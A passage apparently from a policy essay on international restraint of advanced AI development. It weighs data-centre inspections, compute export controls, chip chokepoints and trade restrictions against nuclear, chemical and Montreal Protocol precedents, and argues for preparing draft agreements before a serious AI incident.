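Checks on AI get a "partly" because inspectors could find large data centres more easily than they could tell what the computers inside are doing. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Chemical inspectors work in plants full of trade secrets, which gives some grounds for optimism, but their inspections followed years of negotiation and trials, and work on AI inspections has barely started.

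The Hugging Face breach persuaded executives to ask for slower progress, but it did not persuade either government to require it. A worse incident might persuade them, but waiting for one is dangerous if a single system could cause a global disaster. Nuclear power is different, as Korzekwa observes, because two plants are roughly twice as risky as one. A country can therefore learn from a nuclear accident and still limit the total harm.

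### What policy could change

Of the conditions for restraint, governments can do most about ways to check compliance and substitutes for restricted AI. They can fund better monitoring technology and test it on willing companies before any treaty depends on it. They can also buy specialized AI for science and medicine, and offer other countries reliable access to existing models. Wasil and colleagues find that nuclear and chemical agreements attract members partly by helping them with peaceful uses of the same technology.

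Policy can preserve the chip chokepoint and the small number of frontier developers more easily than it could restore them once lost. Maas suggests redirecting investment in hardware, because the available chips influence which kinds of AI researchers pursue. The hardwired pause would use inference-only chips to influence research deliberately. Export controls need agreement among suppliers, which can be hard to maintain. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus.

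Governments can do little to change how useful AI is, but a treaty can reduce what a country gains by staying out. The Montreal Protocol's members did this by restricting trade with non-members, and an AI coalition could do it by denying chips to outsiders. This would work only if the coalition included the main chip suppliers, and it would not deter a country that could make enough chips itself.

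Governments can prepare for visible harm or a shock, though they cannot safely cause one. Hatz describes Zaidi and Dafoe's research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The opportunity passed as the Cold War began. After a serious AI incident, governments might have much less than seven years to act, so they would need a draft agreement and tested inspection methods beforehand.
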